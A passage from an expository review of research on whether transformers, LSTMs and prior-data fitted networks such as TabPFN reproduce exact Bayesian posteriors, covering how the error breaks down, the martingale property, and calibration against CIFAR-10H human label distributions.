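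| Architecture | Bijections: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

They attribute the pattern to the operations each architecture can carry out. They argue that an LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot update beliefs about something that changes, and that only attention makes it easy to look up any earlier item. They call this a structural theorem, but their evidence for it is experimental. They acknowledge that the results show what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that better starting weights might narrow the gaps.

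On the bijection task, the MLP's failure looks like optimisation error. Agarwal and colleagues state that the MLP received the whole context at once. Suppose the network gives each symbol a logit of −10 if it has already appeared as a partner and 0 if it has not. The softmax then divides almost all the probability equally among the unused symbols, and the excess loss is below 0.0005 nats at every position. These logits are weighted sums of indicators for which symbol stands where, so even logistic regression with one logit per symbol could compute them. (Elsewhere, Agarwal and colleagues describe the MLPs as processing each position separately. If that were true here, the network could not see the earlier pairs, and the failure would be approximation error.)

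There is no such simple argument for the LSTM on hidden Markov models. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits, but Agarwal and colleagues tuned a transformer with almost the same number of parameters for the task and reached 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller. The LSTM's error is only about eight times that of the transformer in the table. Since tuning can change the error by much more than that, training each architecture with a single recipe is not enough to establish what it can represent.

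A follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), provides clearer evidence of optimisation error. The rule in each sequence was equally likely to be an arbitrary bijection of 16 numbers or a rotation, which adds the same constant to every number and wraps around at 16. The first input-output pair is equally probable under both kinds of rule. If the second and third pairs show the same shift as the first, the data are 15 × 14 = 210 times as probable under a rotation as under an arbitrary bijection, so the probability of a rotation is 0.995.

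A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this to within 0.12 bits, after a plateau of 80,000 steps like the plateaus seen with parities. It failed when each sequence gave the numbers new names and listed their order at the start. Enlarging the network 112-fold, to 316 million parameters, did not help. Approximation error should fall as a network grows, so the more likely explanation is that training did not find a solution the larger network could represent.

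Other tests support this. With new names that stayed the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits. A network trained only to read the list of names got every answer right, but one trained to read the list and then do the arithmetic was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A network that can do each part separately should be able to do one after the other if it has enough layers, though Dalal and colleagues do not prove that the larger network can represent the combined calculation.

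Attention may be unnecessary when the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, designed a network that processes each observation separately, averages the results, and uses the average to refine its estimate. They prove that for regular statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, such a network can match the accuracy of maximum likelihood on large data sets, and its size need only grow polynomially with the sample size. Their guarantee for trained networks includes an optimisation error term, which they leave as an assumption.

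### Earlier networks trained to follow Bayes' rule

Agarwal and colleagues describe their work as the "first empirical proof" that neural sequence models can reproduce exact Bayesian posteriors, but Müller, Hollmann and colleagues had compared transformers with exact posteriors four years earlier. Their 2021 paper, *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, which take a whole data set and a new input and return a probability for each possible label of that input. These networks are trained on synthetic data sets drawn from a prior, a distribution over the problems the network might face.

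Suppose every mailbox has its own spam rate and all rates are equally likely. If eight of ten messages in a mailbox are spam, the exact probability that the next one is spam is 9/12 = 0.75. A network trained with cross-entropy on many simulated mailboxes should learn to output this true posterior. If the mailbox's rate is 0.7, an output of 0.75 has an excess loss of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.028 for the maximum-likelihood output of 0.8 in the first section. The network cannot do better on average without more messages.

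Müller and colleagues tested their networks on Gaussian processes, distributions over smooth functions for which the posterior has an exact formula. They turned predicting a number into classification by dividing the number line into intervals and training the network to give each one a probability. On data sets with up to 2,000 examples, the network's loss was very close to that of the exact posterior, and it got closer as the network trained on more data sets. The difference between the two losses is the network's expected divergence from the exact posterior.

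Agarwal and colleagues do not cite this work. Dalal and colleagues cite it but describe such networks as aimed at practical prediction and judged by accuracy, overlooking the Gaussian-process test. The newer experiments added exact answers for discrete problems, a comparison of architectures and an analysis of how the transformers compute their answers. But the claim to be first holds only if it excludes the earlier networks.

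Prior-data fitted networks have since become a practical tool for tabular data, beginning with TabPFN, by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues. The priors for these networks are too complicated for anyone to calculate the posterior exactly, so it is harder to measure how far the networks' predictions are from the correct ones.

### Measuring what remains of the error

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found the earlier evidence limited. Müller and colleagues had used fewer input features than current networks handle and, where they had no exact formula, small data sets. In those cases they compared the network with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates Bayes' rule by averaging over many randomly drawn solutions. This method had a higher loss than the network, so it could not show how far the network was from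 the exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues add that the published code covers only some of the experiments and appears to contain inconsistencies.

Each synthetic problem had four features, and its labels came from a random neural network with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units. A better reference for each problem came from averaging the predictions of 24 long Markov chains, and the loss stopped improving after about 12 chains. The reference now had a lower loss than the prior-data fitted networks, but the difference was small for data sets of 4 to 4,096 examples.

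With 1,024 or more examples, the 10% of inputs where the network diverged most from the reference contributed over 80% of the total divergence, and most of them lay near the boundary between the two labels. At 4,096 examples, the network's divergence from the reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, and for over a third of inputs its prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains. A calibration test would have missed this, because with 64 or more examples the slope relating the outputs to the true probabilities was within 0.03 of the ideal value of 1 for both the network and the reference.

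The error also grew when they multiplied the features by 1.5, 2 or 3, although the rule that produced the labels stayed the same. Larger features are rare under the training distribution, so errors on them added little to the training loss. Richard and Lippmann's networks were similarly least accurate far from zero.

Hülskamp and colleagues split the excess loss into optimisation, estimation and approximation error, as in the first section. To measure the estimation error, they varied the number of synthetic data sets and kept the number of training steps fixed. The gap between each network's loss and that of a network trained on far more data sets shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of data sets, as theory predicts.

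But networks trained separately continued to disagree. Even when trained on more than about 10,000 synthetic data sets, pairs of small TabICLv2 networks, a recent type, chose different labels for 7.6% of the test inputs in real tables, down from 9.1%. Enlarging the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the disagreement only from 7.5% to 5.9%. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to optimisation error, possibly with some approximation error. Part of the disagreement on real tables may also arise because they differ from the synthetic data.

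Averaging removes the part of the error that differs between networks. If the exact probability is 0.7 and two networks output 0.6 and 0.8, they diverge from it by 0.022 and 0.028 nats, but their average is correct. If both output 0.8, averaging changes nothing. In the experiments, averaging four to eight networks improved the log-likelihood on real tables by 1.7% to 3.1% over a typical single network. This gain can be measured without knowing the exact probabilities, but they are needed to measure the error that all the networks share.

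### Which posterior is the right one?

Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that these networks are often trained towards a different target from the one researchers assume. The usual formula infers which problem the data came from using only the labelled examples. But suppose each data set comes from one hospital, and fever predicts infection differently in children's hospitals. A new patient's age is then a clue to the kind of hospital, even before anyone knows the diagnosis. The exact prediction uses this clue, which the usual formula ignores. Cross-entropy leads the network towards the exact prediction, so comparing the network with the usual formula would show an error even if the network's prediction were exact. The two predictions agree once the labelled data have identified the problem.

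According to Hülskamp and colleagues, in earlier experiments on linear regression, a transformer trained on only a few problems made the predictions that were optimal for those few. Above a threshold number of problems, its predictions instead matched the optimum for the whole family the problems came from. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) looks for this threshold in three kinds of task, including predicting draws from an urn. A network trained on more problems than this does not minimise its training loss, but its predictions are closer to the true posterior for new problems.

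One test of Bayesian behaviour needs no reference posterior. Exact Bayesian predictions have the martingale property, which means that the possible predictions after new data, weighted by how likely each is, average to the current prediction. In the mailbox example, the probability of spam is 0.75 after eight spam messages out of ten. If the next message is spam, it rises to 10/13 = 0.769, and otherwise it falls to 9/13 = 0.692. These outcomes have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average is 0.75.

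*PFN-TS* (2026) states that TabPFN and TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, do not satisfy this condition exactly. *Position*, which makes the case for prior-fitted networks, reports that the spread of their predictions shrank slightly over the first few imagined examples and then settled. It also cites a finding that language models satisfy the condition poorly. A violation proves that a network is not exactly Bayesian, but passing the test does not prove that its predictions are right, because a network that ignores the data and always outputs 0.5 also passes.

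### Images labelled by many people

Nobody knows the true posterior for photographs, but asking many people to label the same picture gives an estimate. CIFAR-10H contains such labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports an average of about 51 human judgments per image and some disagreement on 5,607 images.

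Fifty-one votes give only a rough estimate. If 70% of all people would call a blurry picture a cat, the share in a sample of 51 has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. With two plausible labels, even a perfect model would diverge from the votes by about 0.01 nats, by the d/(2n) rule for logistic regression. The votes also estimate specifically what a randomly chosen person would call the picture. A classifier learns that posterior only if its training labels arose in the same way.

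Recent networks are much further from the human votes than sampling noise can explain. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026), the votes have an average entropy of 0.147 nats. A network trained on each image's majority label had a loss of 0.936 nats against the votes, a divergence of 0.789. Training on the full distribution of votes reduced the divergence to 0.622. A rule that is given only each image's majority label, and outputs the average votes for images with that label, has a divergence of 0.095. Most of the networks' error must therefore come from choosing wrong labels or giving the wrong confidence to right ones, rather than from missing finer differences between, say, two cat pictures.

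The rule gets every majority label right, so accuracy against those labels shows none of this 0.095. Calibration against majority labels can also mislead, as in the earlier wolf photograph example. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* measures the effect on synthetic data with three clusters of points and known label probabilities. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. The study trained a small network on majority labels, then fitted a temperature to additional majority labels. The calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn from the true probabilities rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature of 0.62 increased the network's confidence, which was already too high.

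On CIFAR-10H, the same study fitted temperatures for a ResNet-50, a common image network. The best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of votes. The network was overconfident by either measure, but fitting to majority labels corrected this too little.

Replacing each majority label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator was enough to match calibration on the full distribution. This works because each label is drawn with probability equal to its share of the votes, so the expected cross-entropy is the same as with all the votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) applies this idea to training, comparing a network that learns from the full distribution of votes with one that receives them as single labels. Both losses have the same minimum, but as the title indicates, the two methods reach different basins.
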